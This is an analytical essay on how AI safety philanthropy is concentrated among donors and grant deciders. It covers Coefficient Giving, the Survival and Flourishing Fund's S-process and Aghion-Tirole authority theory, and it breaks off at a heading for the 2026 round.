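# Donors and deciders in AI safety funding: two kinds of concentration

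## Who gives the money and who decides where it goes

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. AI companies and government institutes do part of the work. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they depend heavily on philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the small-grants platform Manifund, profiles thirteen funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the biggest.

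The word "funder" covers two roles that often fall to different people. A donor is the person, family, company or foundation that gives the money. A decider is the person or team whose judgement determines whether a grant is made, even if someone else formally approves it. Donor concentration is the degree to which the money comes from few donors, and decision concentration is the degree to which few deciders direct it. A field can have a lot of one and little of the other. If a hundred donors pay into a fund with a single manager, donor concentration is low but decision concentration is high, and an applicant whom the manager turns down gets none of the money those donors put into the fund. Conversely, a billionaire who gives equal budgets to a dozen independent evaluators spreads out the decisions even though all the money comes from one donor.

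The cases cover 2022 to 2026. Coefficient Giving has a single staff, one main donor and a growing number of other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has one main donor and a dozen evaluators. At Lightcone Commons, several donors share evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund have many donors and very few managers. Two main donors also stopped giving during this period, the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and Good Ventures, in part, in 2024. The final case is the new donors from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

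### The route from donor to grantee

Large donors rarely give money directly to research groups. They usually put it first in a legal vehicle, such as a private foundation, a donor-advised fund or a pooled fund. Good Ventures, the private foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor, or an organisation acting for the donor, recommends grants from the account, but the charity has the final legal say. A pooled fund takes money from several donors, and one team makes grants from it.

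Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the organisation chooses its grants. An investigator on the staff finds a person or organisation worth talking to and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague agrees, the investigator begins a full investigation, which typically takes one to three months and about twenty hours of the applicant's time. It covers what the applicant wants to do, what might go wrong and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. The investigator then puts a longer case to senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two.

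At that point the grant has only "conditional approval", because the company that employs most of the staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to another body, which may be its own grantmaking affiliate, Good Ventures, or an organization that hosts donor-advised funds, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body runs legal checks, gives formal approval and pays the grant. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for a nonprofit in the United States and 76 days for a university abroad.

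A donor who uses an adviser still has to approve each grant. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation, after which at least two team members must consider the opportunity exceptional. The team then sends its donors a written report that includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its results. If the donors approve, the money moves from their own foundations or donor-advised funds. Donors can also pay into one of Longview's funds, in which case Longview chooses the grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* offers this option to people who give more than $1 million a year.

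Donors to a pooled fund consent once, when they give. At the Long Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the grant went through if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. Donors had picked the managers but had no part in these decisions. When the managers stepped back in August 2026, they closed the fund. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* gives donors' trust in those particular people as the reason.

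In regranting, a donor or platform gives a person, called a regrantor, a budget to spend on their own judgement. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) likens regrantors to part-time programme officers and reports that thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025. Donors can support the whole programme, back particular regrantors or propose new ones. Manifund checks that each grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission, but leaves the regrantor to judge the merits.

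The Survival and Flourishing Fund engages evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, for each funding round. They state how much good they think each additional dollar to each applicant would do. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), software then simulates what would happen if the donor delegated more or less of the money to each Recommender. The donor decides how much to defer to each Recommender only after they have evaluated the applicants. In an earlier round, donors could also adjust the final amounts.

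### Formal and real authority

Final approval of a grant can have very little effect on where the money goes. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving staff conditionally approved received funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* adds that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation makes grants in this area only at Coefficient's recommendation. The foundation could refuse a recommendation, but its checks are legal ones, and it has no list of other AI safety projects to fund instead.

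*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever holds the information. In the paper's model, a principal (think of the donor) and an agent (the grantmaker) face several projects that look identical until someone studies them, which takes effort. For each party, at least one of the projects is bad. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal has learned, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent has learned, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing without information might get her a worse project. If neither has learned, no project goes ahead.

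The agent's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the principal could overrule him every time. Suppose, for illustration, that a donor has time to understand one grant in ten (E = 0.1) and her staff understand nine in ten (e = 0.9). She has all the formal authority but relatively little real authority, because her own choice settles 10% of cases and her staff's choice settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The other 9% produce no grant.

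How much a donor studies depends on how far she trusts the agent. Aghion and Tirole write α for congruence, the fraction of her best possible payoff B that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. Her gain from informing herself is then (1 − αe) × B. If e is 0.9, the gain is 0.73 of B when α is 0.3, but only 0.19 of B when α is 0.9, which may not justify much study. Also, the more often she steps in, the less the agent gains from finding good projects, and the less he looks. Deferring to him may therefore be sensible, though she will end up endorsing some projects that suit him better than they suit her. In a field where grantmakers have research tastes of their own, this is one way a single staff can influence what a group of donors supports.

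Donors in AI safety have strong reasons to sit at the low-E end. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* warns that finding and vetting grantees can take individual philanthropists too much time. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* recommends pooled funds with specialised grantmakers for global catastrophic risks because the field moves quickly and impact is hard to measure. Coefficient has an obvious interest in donors believing this, but the reasons look sound. Donors also defer more when impact is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole call information "soft" when the other party cannot verify it, and a judgement that one research agenda is more promising than another is extremely soft. Even a donor who reads the whole write-up is therefore mostly deciding whether to trust its author.

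In a post updated in March 2017, Open Philanthropy explained that each grant needed approval from both Tuna, who was its president and one of its donors, and Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. Under its "50/40/10 rule", the two had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could be grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10% didn't have to meet either test. Tuna and Karnofsky thus accepted that up to half of an officer's grantmaking might rest on that officer's judgement alone.

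Donors keep some real authority, partly because they can leave a grantmaker. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal can still insist on evidence that a proposal is not of a kind she would regret, provided she can verify the evidence. A donor can easily verify that a grant pays for lobbying, but would struggle to verify that it pays for the best available interpretability research (work on how AI models function internally). This suggests that donors keep control over topics and types of activity, while grantmakers control the choice within them.

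High approval rates are hard to interpret as evidence of who decides where the money goes. If a donor accepts nearly everything the staff propose, she may be deferring to them, or they may have learned what she would refuse and stopped proposing it. The two cases look the same in a list of grants and can be told apart only when the donor and staff visibly want different things.

Whoever chooses which people to talk to makes a large part of the funding decision before any approval stage begins. Coefficient Giving typically identifies most of its grantees itself. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not answer most proposals.

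Aghion and Tirole's model also implies that new donors may not disperse power. They list conditions that shift control towards the subordinate: an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, and several superiors instead of one. Having several superiors divides the reward for checking the subordinate's decisions. A donor who supplies a fifth of a fund gets a fifth of the benefit from catching a bad grant but does all the work of catching it. Adding donors behind the same staff could therefore give that staff more control. Aghion and Tirole were writing about firms, and a donor who strongly wants to be involved may not calculate this way, but there is no reason to assume that decision concentration falls when donor concentration does.

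### Counting donors and deciders

A simple count misleads when shares are unequal. A parliament with two big parties and eight tiny ones hardly has a ten-party system, so political scientists weight the count. Laakso and Taagepera introduced their "effective number" in 1979, according to the description of the dataset *Effective number of parties*. Election Updates, a Caltech blog, explains that the effective number is calculated by squaring each share, adding the squares and taking the reciprocal.

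Effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The effective number equals the plain count when all shares are equal and is lower otherwise.

Here are three ways of giving away $100 million.

| Arrangement | Donor shares | Effective donors | Decider shares | Effective deciders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
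| Five equal donors follow one staff | 20% each | 5 | 100% | 1 |
| One donor gives five evaluators equal budgets | 100% | 1 | 20% each | 5 |
| Five equal donors let the same adviser direct 60% and decide the rest themselves | 20% each | 5 | 60% for the adviser, 8% for each donor | 2.6 |

With the shared adviser, each of the five donors gives $20 million, lets the adviser direct $12 million and directs the other $8 million alone. The adviser directs 0.6 of the total and each donor directs 0.08. The squares of these six shares add up to 0.36 + 5 × 0.0064 = 0.392, and 1 / 0.392 is about 2.6.

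If fifty donors giving $2 million each replaced the five, on the same terms, the effective number of donors would rise from 5 to 50, but the effective number of deciders would rise only to about 2.75. As long as every donor lets the same adviser allocate 60% of their money, the effective number of deciders cannot exceed 1 / 0.36, or roughly 2.8, however many donors join.

*The Anatomy of Concentration* (Ahern, Kong and Yan, 2024) argues that the Herfindahl index is biased because it gives too much weight to how even the shares are and too little to the number of firms. The paper traces widely cited evidence of rising industrial employment concentration to that weighting. A plain count of deciders is therefore useful alongside the index. The shared-adviser arrangement has six deciders, and for somebody who needs $50,000 and one sympathetic reader, that count is arguably the better measure.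 Somebody who needs $30 million for a project must win over the adviser or persuade four of the five donors to pool what they control.

The result is also only as accurate as the shares used to calculate it, and assigning shares to deciders requires judging who has real authority. The count of five for the donor with five evaluators assumes that she accepts their choices. If she overrode them on half of the money, she would have a 50% share and each evaluator would have 10%, so the effective number of deciders would drop to 3.3.

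### What counts as diversity

Neither number shows where the money ends up. Diversity here means the range of research agendas, strategies and kinds of organisation that can get funded and stay funded. Manifund's list of funders' priorities suggests how wide this range could be. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's founding donor, wants to support liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI. Macroscopic's interests include the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and Astralis on Europe and Asia, including China.

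A large number of grants is weak evidence of diversity. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 small, fast grants by 1 November 2026, totalling $9.15 million. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160 million to the AI safety organisation Resolution. The number of deciders does not necessarily determine diversity either. One team may deliberately spread its money across approaches it partly doubts, and a dozen evaluators with the same training and friends may all pick the same twenty groups.

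The definition includes staying funded because the deciders who can start a project often can't sustain it. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors put up the first $143,000 for Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Of the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin, only Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give more than that across all their grantees in 2026.

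## Coefficient Giving: one staff, one main donor and a growing number of others

Cari Tuna left journalism in 2011 to work full-time on giving away the fortune that her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, had made as a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India, the couple have given more than $4 billion and still hold about $11 billion personally and about $10 billion in their foundation, Good Ventures. Almost all of their grants come through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which Tuna spun out of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2017. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations.

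Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says the organisation always meant to serve other donors too. When it changed its name in November 2025, it gave this as the reason it had stayed separate from Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The same day, it turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could support. It already had two funds of this kind. In 2024, a donor who had independently chosen lead poisoning as a cause suggested a pooled fund, and twelve partners eventually committed over $125 million to the Lead Exposure Action Fund. The Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress, followed in 2025 with $120 million.

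Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million on the organisation's advice in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Berger reported the second figure in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), along with a total of more than $1 billion across all causes, up over 50% from 2024. These donors' share of the total therefore rose from roughly 15% to roughly 20%.

That growth is real, but it raises the effective number of donors only slightly. If Good Ventures supplied 80% of the money and one other donor supplied the rest, the effective number would be 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. If a hundred equal donors supplied the rest, it would be about 1.6. For the effective number to reach 2, Good Ventures' share would have to fall to about 71%, even with an unlimited number of small donors supplying the rest.

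### How much of the outside money goes to AI safety

Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown of the outside money by cause. The best available indication is an Associated Press interview with Tuna, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy ran as *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). It put the outside money at more than $300 million over two years and reported that most of it had gone to global health.

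If "most" means more than half, less than $150 million of outside donors' money was left for AI safety, farm animal welfare, biosecurity, economic growth and every other cause outside health. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, a total of $519 million. Even if all the outside money that didn't go to health had gone to AI safety, it would have made up at most about 29% of that total.

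The true share was probably much lower. Forbes India names two outside donors, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Google co-founder Larry Page. Both belong to a group that helped seed the lead and abundance funds. But some advised donors may prefer to stay anonymous, and a donor to a politically sensitive AI group has more reason to do so than a donor to a lead-paint campaign.

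Other donors' giving for AI safety may well have grown since then, but so has Good Ventures' contribution. In May 2026, Coefficient staff expected Good Ventures to supply about $1 billion for AI grants that year. Other donors would have to give about $400 million on the staff's advice to bring Good Ventures' share down to 71%.

### Pooled funds and advice

Outside donors can pay into one of Coefficient's pooled funds or ask for a "menu" of recommended grants and choose from it themselves. Coefficient Giving offers both free of charge and invites enquiries from people who want to give over $250,000 a year (*Partner With Us*).

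Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published six weeks before the organization changed its name, said that its work with other donors in this area was typically to advise them on their own giving. At the time, it was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security. By May 2026, its staff put the number in the dozens, including some donors with billions of dollars to give.

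Coefficient Giving deliberately prefers advising donors to pooling their money. Groups that work on policy need funders whom legislators and journalists can identify, and a pooled fund would put Coefficient's name on every donor's money. When it announced the new funds, Coefficient recommended custom menus for areas where a varied set of funders matters most and for donors who like to make their own decisions.

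The AI programme is now called the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Like the other former programmes, it has in principle been open to outside money since November 2025. The announcement set no special terms for it and named no outside donor to it, and *Partner With Us* uses the lead and abundance funds as its examples of pooling. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving told applicants that Good Ventures might fund strong applications. Although the AI fund is set up to pool money from several donors, it therefore appears from public information to be a Good Ventures programme in practice.

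One private donor who works with Coefficient Giving on AI safety and farm animal welfare chooses grants one at a time, but from a list that the staff draw up. The staff assess hundreds of opportunities a year and show each partner the ones where they think that partner's money would make the most difference.

How far an advised donor counts as a separate decider depends on how often she departs from the staff's recommendations, which an outsider cannot observe. The effect on the overall count is modest, though. Suppose Good Ventures supplies 80% of the money and follows the staff, while twenty advised donors supply 1% each. The effective number of deciders is one if all twenty defer to the staff, and only about 1.6 if they all ignore the staff completely.

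### How an AI grant gets approved

Several teams divide the AI work, mostly by themes such as technical safety research or governance. However, a newer team led by Claire Zabel plans for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney now oversees US AI policy, the Abundance and Growth Fund, and government relations.

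Within a team, an investigator still starts the process, but fewer people now have to agree. Under the rule in 2017, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky both approved every grant. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The technical safety team had already tried a different approval process in 2025, for an open call for research proposals. Decisions have also become faster. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The grant will help him set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

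The individuals who recommend grants can influence where very large sums go. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops methods for keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards. Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development.

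Coefficient's 2026 updates give no headcount for AI grantmakers. In May 2026, the organisation expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. As a crude estimate, moving $1 billion a year at those rates would take 10 to 33 people. Staff time is the main constraint on growth, and Berger planned to hire about 70 people across all causes in 2026.

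One could therefore argue that Coefficient contains twenty or thirty deciders rather than one. Berger's letter gives this view some support, as he wants to give more autonomy to people lower in the organisation and writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches. Grantmakers who work together can also disagree about a research agenda.

For an applicant, however, the number of grantmakers matters less than the fact that they work for one organisation. Because the teams mostly divide the field by theme, an interpretability group that fails to persuade the technical safety team will rarely find a second team with a budget for the same work. The grantmakers also share a leadership that sets budgets and strategy, and a common standard for what is worth funding. It seems right to count the organisation as one decider whose staff have varied opinions.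 A field with thirty independent grantmakers, each with $30 million, would give the same applicant many more chances.

Berger's letter also describes two ways of working that would give the staff different amounts of influence. In the "marginalist" mode, a grantmaker funds any proposal that clears a bar for cost-effectiveness, regardless of the strategy behind it. In the other, a grantmaker takes ownership of a problem, works out what is missing and recruits someone to build it. Berger wants more of the second but warns that its main danger is that a funder starts to treat grantees like subcontractors.

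The AI teams have moved in the direction he describes. They paused an open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders for organisations they thought should exist. There is good reason to do this, because the most useful project may be one that nobody applies to do. But a search for founders starts from ideas the staff already have, while an open call can bring in ideas they would never have had. Decision concentration can therefore increase even if the number of deciders and their budgets stay the same.

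### What Good Ventures decides

Tuna and Moskovitz exert most of their influence before anyone writes up a grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and the other three members are Moskovitz, Berger and GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. Tuna also chairs the board of the research arm, where Moskovitz has a seat. She doesn't usually talk to grantees, but she and Berger take a weekly walk to discuss matters such as strategy and how quickly they can distribute money.

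This helps explain how Good Ventures can accept nearly every recommendation and still have a large influence. The staff know the limits of what it will fund. It has declined some opportunities they considered outstanding, and in 2024 it withdrew from some areas altogether.

An outside donor can turn down anything the staff propose to her, but Tuna and Moskovitz hold half the seats on the board that oversees the staff. If she and Good Ventures disagreed about which problems the staff should work on, the staff would presumably follow Good Ventures.

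### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient in a single grant, more than the $157 million that Coefficient's technical safety team gave through more than 200 grants in all of 2025. Resolution is a new nonprofit under Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous methods for alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Berger calls the grant Coefficient's biggest yet for technical AI safety.

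Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. The base includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure, so people outside Coefficient will choose who receives a small part of the money.

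Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at the start, but Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results to show. The case shows one advantage of concentration, because a single staff with a rich donor could give a new organisation years of financial security in six weeks, and few other funders could have made a commitment of this size. It also leaves Resolution's plans dependent on that staff's continued confidence, at least until other donors arrive.

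Resolution is part of a wider pattern. More than half of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that covers AI and biosecurity, date from 2026. It committed $352 million to AI in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion for the year. As recently as March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes so much staff time.

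### Coefficient's own case for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field, argued that it was too dominant and gave four reasons for wanting other donors.

Some excellent projects fall outside what Good Ventures will support, so Coefficient's staff can see their value but have no money to give them. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures.

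Other grantees could take Good Ventures' money but don't want too much of it. Right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are visibly right of centre, and groups that work on European policy benefit from European ones. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. Once such a grantee has reached its limit, Good Ventures can give more only if someone else does, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Coefficient has occasionally formalised this by offering one-to-one matches.

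The third reason is that the staff can make mistakes. Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for a large share of the field's philanthropy, and that others can correct its blind spots and make different bets.

Finally, Coefficient thinks the field has too little money. It estimates that philanthropy for climate risk was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. This is a reason for any donor, including Good Ventures, to give more, but it has no bearing on who should decide how the money is spent.

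Coefficient concludes that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grant, which only just meets the foundation's bar for funding. It shows no calculation, but we can use the matching effect to work out what the claim requires. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the marginal grant and v units at a grantee that wants at most half its money from Good Ventures. The outside donor's dollar does v units directly. It also allows Good Ventures to add a dollar, which does another v units but would have done 1 unit elsewhere.

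Gain per outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

A multiple of 2 requires v to be 1.5, and a multiple of 5 requires it to be 3. If v is 1, the match adds nothing, because Good Ventures has moved a dollar between two equally good uses. If Good Ventures won't fund a project, there is no match, and v itself has to be between 2 and 5 for a multiple in that range.

These values are plausible, since a restriction unrelated to quality will leave some very good projects short of money. But they are Coefficient's own estimates, and Coefficient wants donors to take its advice. More importantly for the question of concentration, v measures how good the staff think a project is. If they wrongly dismiss a project, they will give it a low v and won't offer it to any donor, however valuable it would be.

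### Which problems advised donors can solve

Donors who follow Coefficient's advice can solve the problem of scope. The staff have already found the conservative policy group and want it funded. They need only a donor without Good Ventures' restrictions, who doesn't have to know anything about AI policy.

The other donors can only partly solve the problem of dependence on one source. Suppose a think tank gets 40% of its budget from Good Ventures and 15% from each of four other donors, all of whom rely on Coefficient. It can give five names to a politician who asks who pays for its work. But all five funders depend on the same judgement, so if the Coefficient grantmaker who follows the think tank loses faith in it, they may all leave at about the same time.

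Blind spots are harder still, as Coefficient's example shows. The organisation was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. In the March 2026 letter, it dates the change to early 2025, when staff saw that more capable models had made safety experiments more tractable. They concluded that progress now depended more on money and talent than on finding useful research paradigms. Technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

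Suppose a donor had asked the organisation in early 2024 for a list of technical safety grants she could fund. The staff who drew it up would have been the same people who later said they had been moving too slowly. If they were slow because they underrated this kind of research, they would have underrated it for her too. If they valued it but lacked the time to act, her request would have joined the same queue. Either way, her money would have done little to close the gap unless she had brought ideas of her own.

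The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which did put money into the gap, was an independent pooled fund with its own managers. Coefficient says it is glad the fund was making some technical safety grants before Coefficient scaled up. This is only one example, and Coefficient chose it, but an adviser would have little reason to choose it if following its advice were enough.

Some advised donors could widen what the staff look at. The lead fund grew out of a donor's suggestion, although Coefficient was already one of the largest funders of work on lead. Coefficient also offers to investigate new areas jointly with donors, and it runs "learning journeys" for people who want to understand a field before they give. Tuna told the Associated Press that most of the organisation's funding partners do not belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the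 most good and that shaped much of Coefficient's approach. Donors with other backgrounds may ask questions that the staff wouldn't think to ask. This helps most when the staff have overlooked a subject. It helps much less when they have studied it and reached the wrong conclusion, because they will then give the donor that conclusion as advice.

A donor who wants to correct such mistakes needs a second opinion, and Coefficient will sometimes direct her to one. It offers to connect donors with pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and describes both as independent of it. Longview's independence is somewhat limited, since Coefficient gave it general operating support in its early years. Longview and Coefficient can also recommend the same groups. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for transformative AI, has told potential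 supporters that both evaluated and endorsed it and were pitching it to their donors. Both may have endorsed Forethought because it is very good, and their endorsements are stronger evidence of that if they reached them separately, but a donor can't easily find out whether they did.

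## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: one main donor and a dozen evaluators

Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer at Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). He was the only donor in the 2024 and 2025 rounds and the largest of several in some earlier rounds. He relies on about a dozen part-time evaluators.

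*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with giving through a foundation, where the donor provides money and general direction, then defers to the foundation on the details. In the S-process, the donor picks several evaluators, who each describe what they would do with every possible budget and compete to convince the donor. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, thinks the competition matters because a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front. Evaluators who compete for the same money have more reason to tell the donor where they disagree.

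### How the S-process works

People make the first cut in the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation). According to Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, about forty "speculators" read the applications, each with a budget of around $250,000. Any of them can make a small, fast speculation grant, which also guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. Evaluators can add applications that have no speculation grant, but over 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had one.

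The speculators therefore largely decide which applications the evaluators consider. An unusual project has a reasonable chance at this stage because it needs the support of only one speculator. Speculators who spot good projects early get bigger budgets in later rounds.

If the evaluators later recommend less than the speculation grant, the applicant keeps the larger amount. This happened to seven organisations in 2025, at a total cost of $590,000.

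The evaluators then skim the applications and study some closely. For each project they might support, they draw a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards, because the first $100,000 might keep a research group running, while the tenth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office.

Software turns these curves into a provisional set of grants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes a basic method in which participants take turns giving the next slice of money to the project where they think it would do the most good, given what every project has already received. The evaluators then discuss the results and revise their curves.

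Tallinn draws curves too, one for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that evaluator direct another dollar. These curves determine how much of the budget each evaluator gets. He can change them as he learns more, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final grants.

The software adds one more participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages all the evaluators' curves with equal weight and recommends grants based on that average.

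### How a project with one supporter gets funded

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide among three projects in slices of $100,000. The table shows how much good each thinks the first, second, third and fourth slice would do. The numbers are invented.

| Evaluator | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
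| Ben | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 9, 3, 1, 0 |
| Average | 8, 6.5, 5, 3.5 | 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5 | 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 |

If the donor trusts them equally, they take turns. Ana starts and gives $100,000 to X, which she values at 10. Ben gives his first slice to Z, which he values at 9. Ana then gives a second slice to X, because she values it at 8 and a first slice for Y at 7. Ben now values a third slice for X at 4, a first slice for Y at 5 and a second slice for Z at 3, so he chooses Y. The final grants are $200,000 for X, $100,000 for Y and $100,000 for Z.

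A committee that used the average scores would give X $300,000, Y $100,000 and Z nothing. Ana thinks Z is worthless, and her zeros pull its average below those of the other options. In the S-process she can decline to spend her own share on Z, but she can't stop Ben from spending his on it.

Z's grant depends surprisingly little on the donor's opinion of Ben. If the donor let Ana direct three slices and Ben only one, Ben would still choose Z, and the final grants would be the same. Z would lose its money only if the donor stopped deferring to Ben entirely or removed the grant at the end.

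The real rounds work similarly. In 2025, the fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two evaluators publicly disendorsed it. The fund says it designed the process to look for excitement from at least one evaluator rather than from all of them.

This protects unusual ideas but also overrated ones. When twelve people estimate a project's value, the most enthusiastic is often the one who has overestimated it most, and that person's estimate can be enough to get it funded. The evaluators should catch some of these errors in discussion, and Tallinn can defer less to an evaluator whose favourites look weak.

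### What the tracks funded in 2025

The 2025 round had six evaluators in a Main Track and three each in two specialised tracks. Freedom Track evaluators looked for work on individual liberties and on preventing AI from concentrating authority. Fairness Track evaluators looked for work that would spread AI's benefits and give disempowered people more say over it. All twelve could recommend any eligible application. Together with the Synthetic Mean, they recommended $34.33 million, and the fund published 88 recommendations. About 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

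The published amounts make it possible to compare the tracks.

| Track | Evaluators | Planned | Recommended | Projects supported | Supported by no other track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | 60 | 11 |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | 71 | 19 |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | 21 | 3 |

The Synthetic Mean accounts for the other $3.58 million. Excluding it, 33 of the 88 projects had support from only one track. If each of those tracks had deferred to the others' judgement, these projects, more than a third of the list, might not have been included.

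Two tracks that fund the same project can still give it very different amounts. The Main Track recommended $1.245 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and the Freedom Track only $26,000. The overlap between two tracks is better measured by taking the share of its money that each track gave to each project, keeping the smaller of the two shares, and adding these up over all projects. The total is 100% if the tracks divide their money identically and zero if they have no project in common. It is about 32% for Main and Freedom, 10% for Main and Fairness, and 7% for Freedom and Fairness.

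Main and Freedom thus chose quite different organisations, but the kinds of work they supported overlapped a good deal. Both recommended large amounts for the AI Policy Institute, Palisade Research and the Foundation for American Innovation. The clearest difference was in biosecurity, where Main recommended almost $2.2 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA, and Freedom recommended $77,000. Freedom recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS, a research organisation for which Main recommended only $12,000.

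The Freedom Track's theme explains little of this. Applications that targeted freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all evaluators combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund remarked that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions meant less. The differences between Main and Freedom probably had more to do with who was in each track.

The Fairness Track did add a different kind of work. It was the only track to support a responsible AI lab at Cornell, the AI & Democracy Foundation and a collaboration with a Berkeley cybersecurity centre. Those three recommendations totalled $506,000, about 1.5% of the round.

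All these figures probably understate how much the evaluators agreed, because an evaluator who sees that others have already covered a project's needs has little reason to add money, even if she likes it very much. Still, it would be hard to explain a 7% overlap entirely in that way.

### The 2026 round

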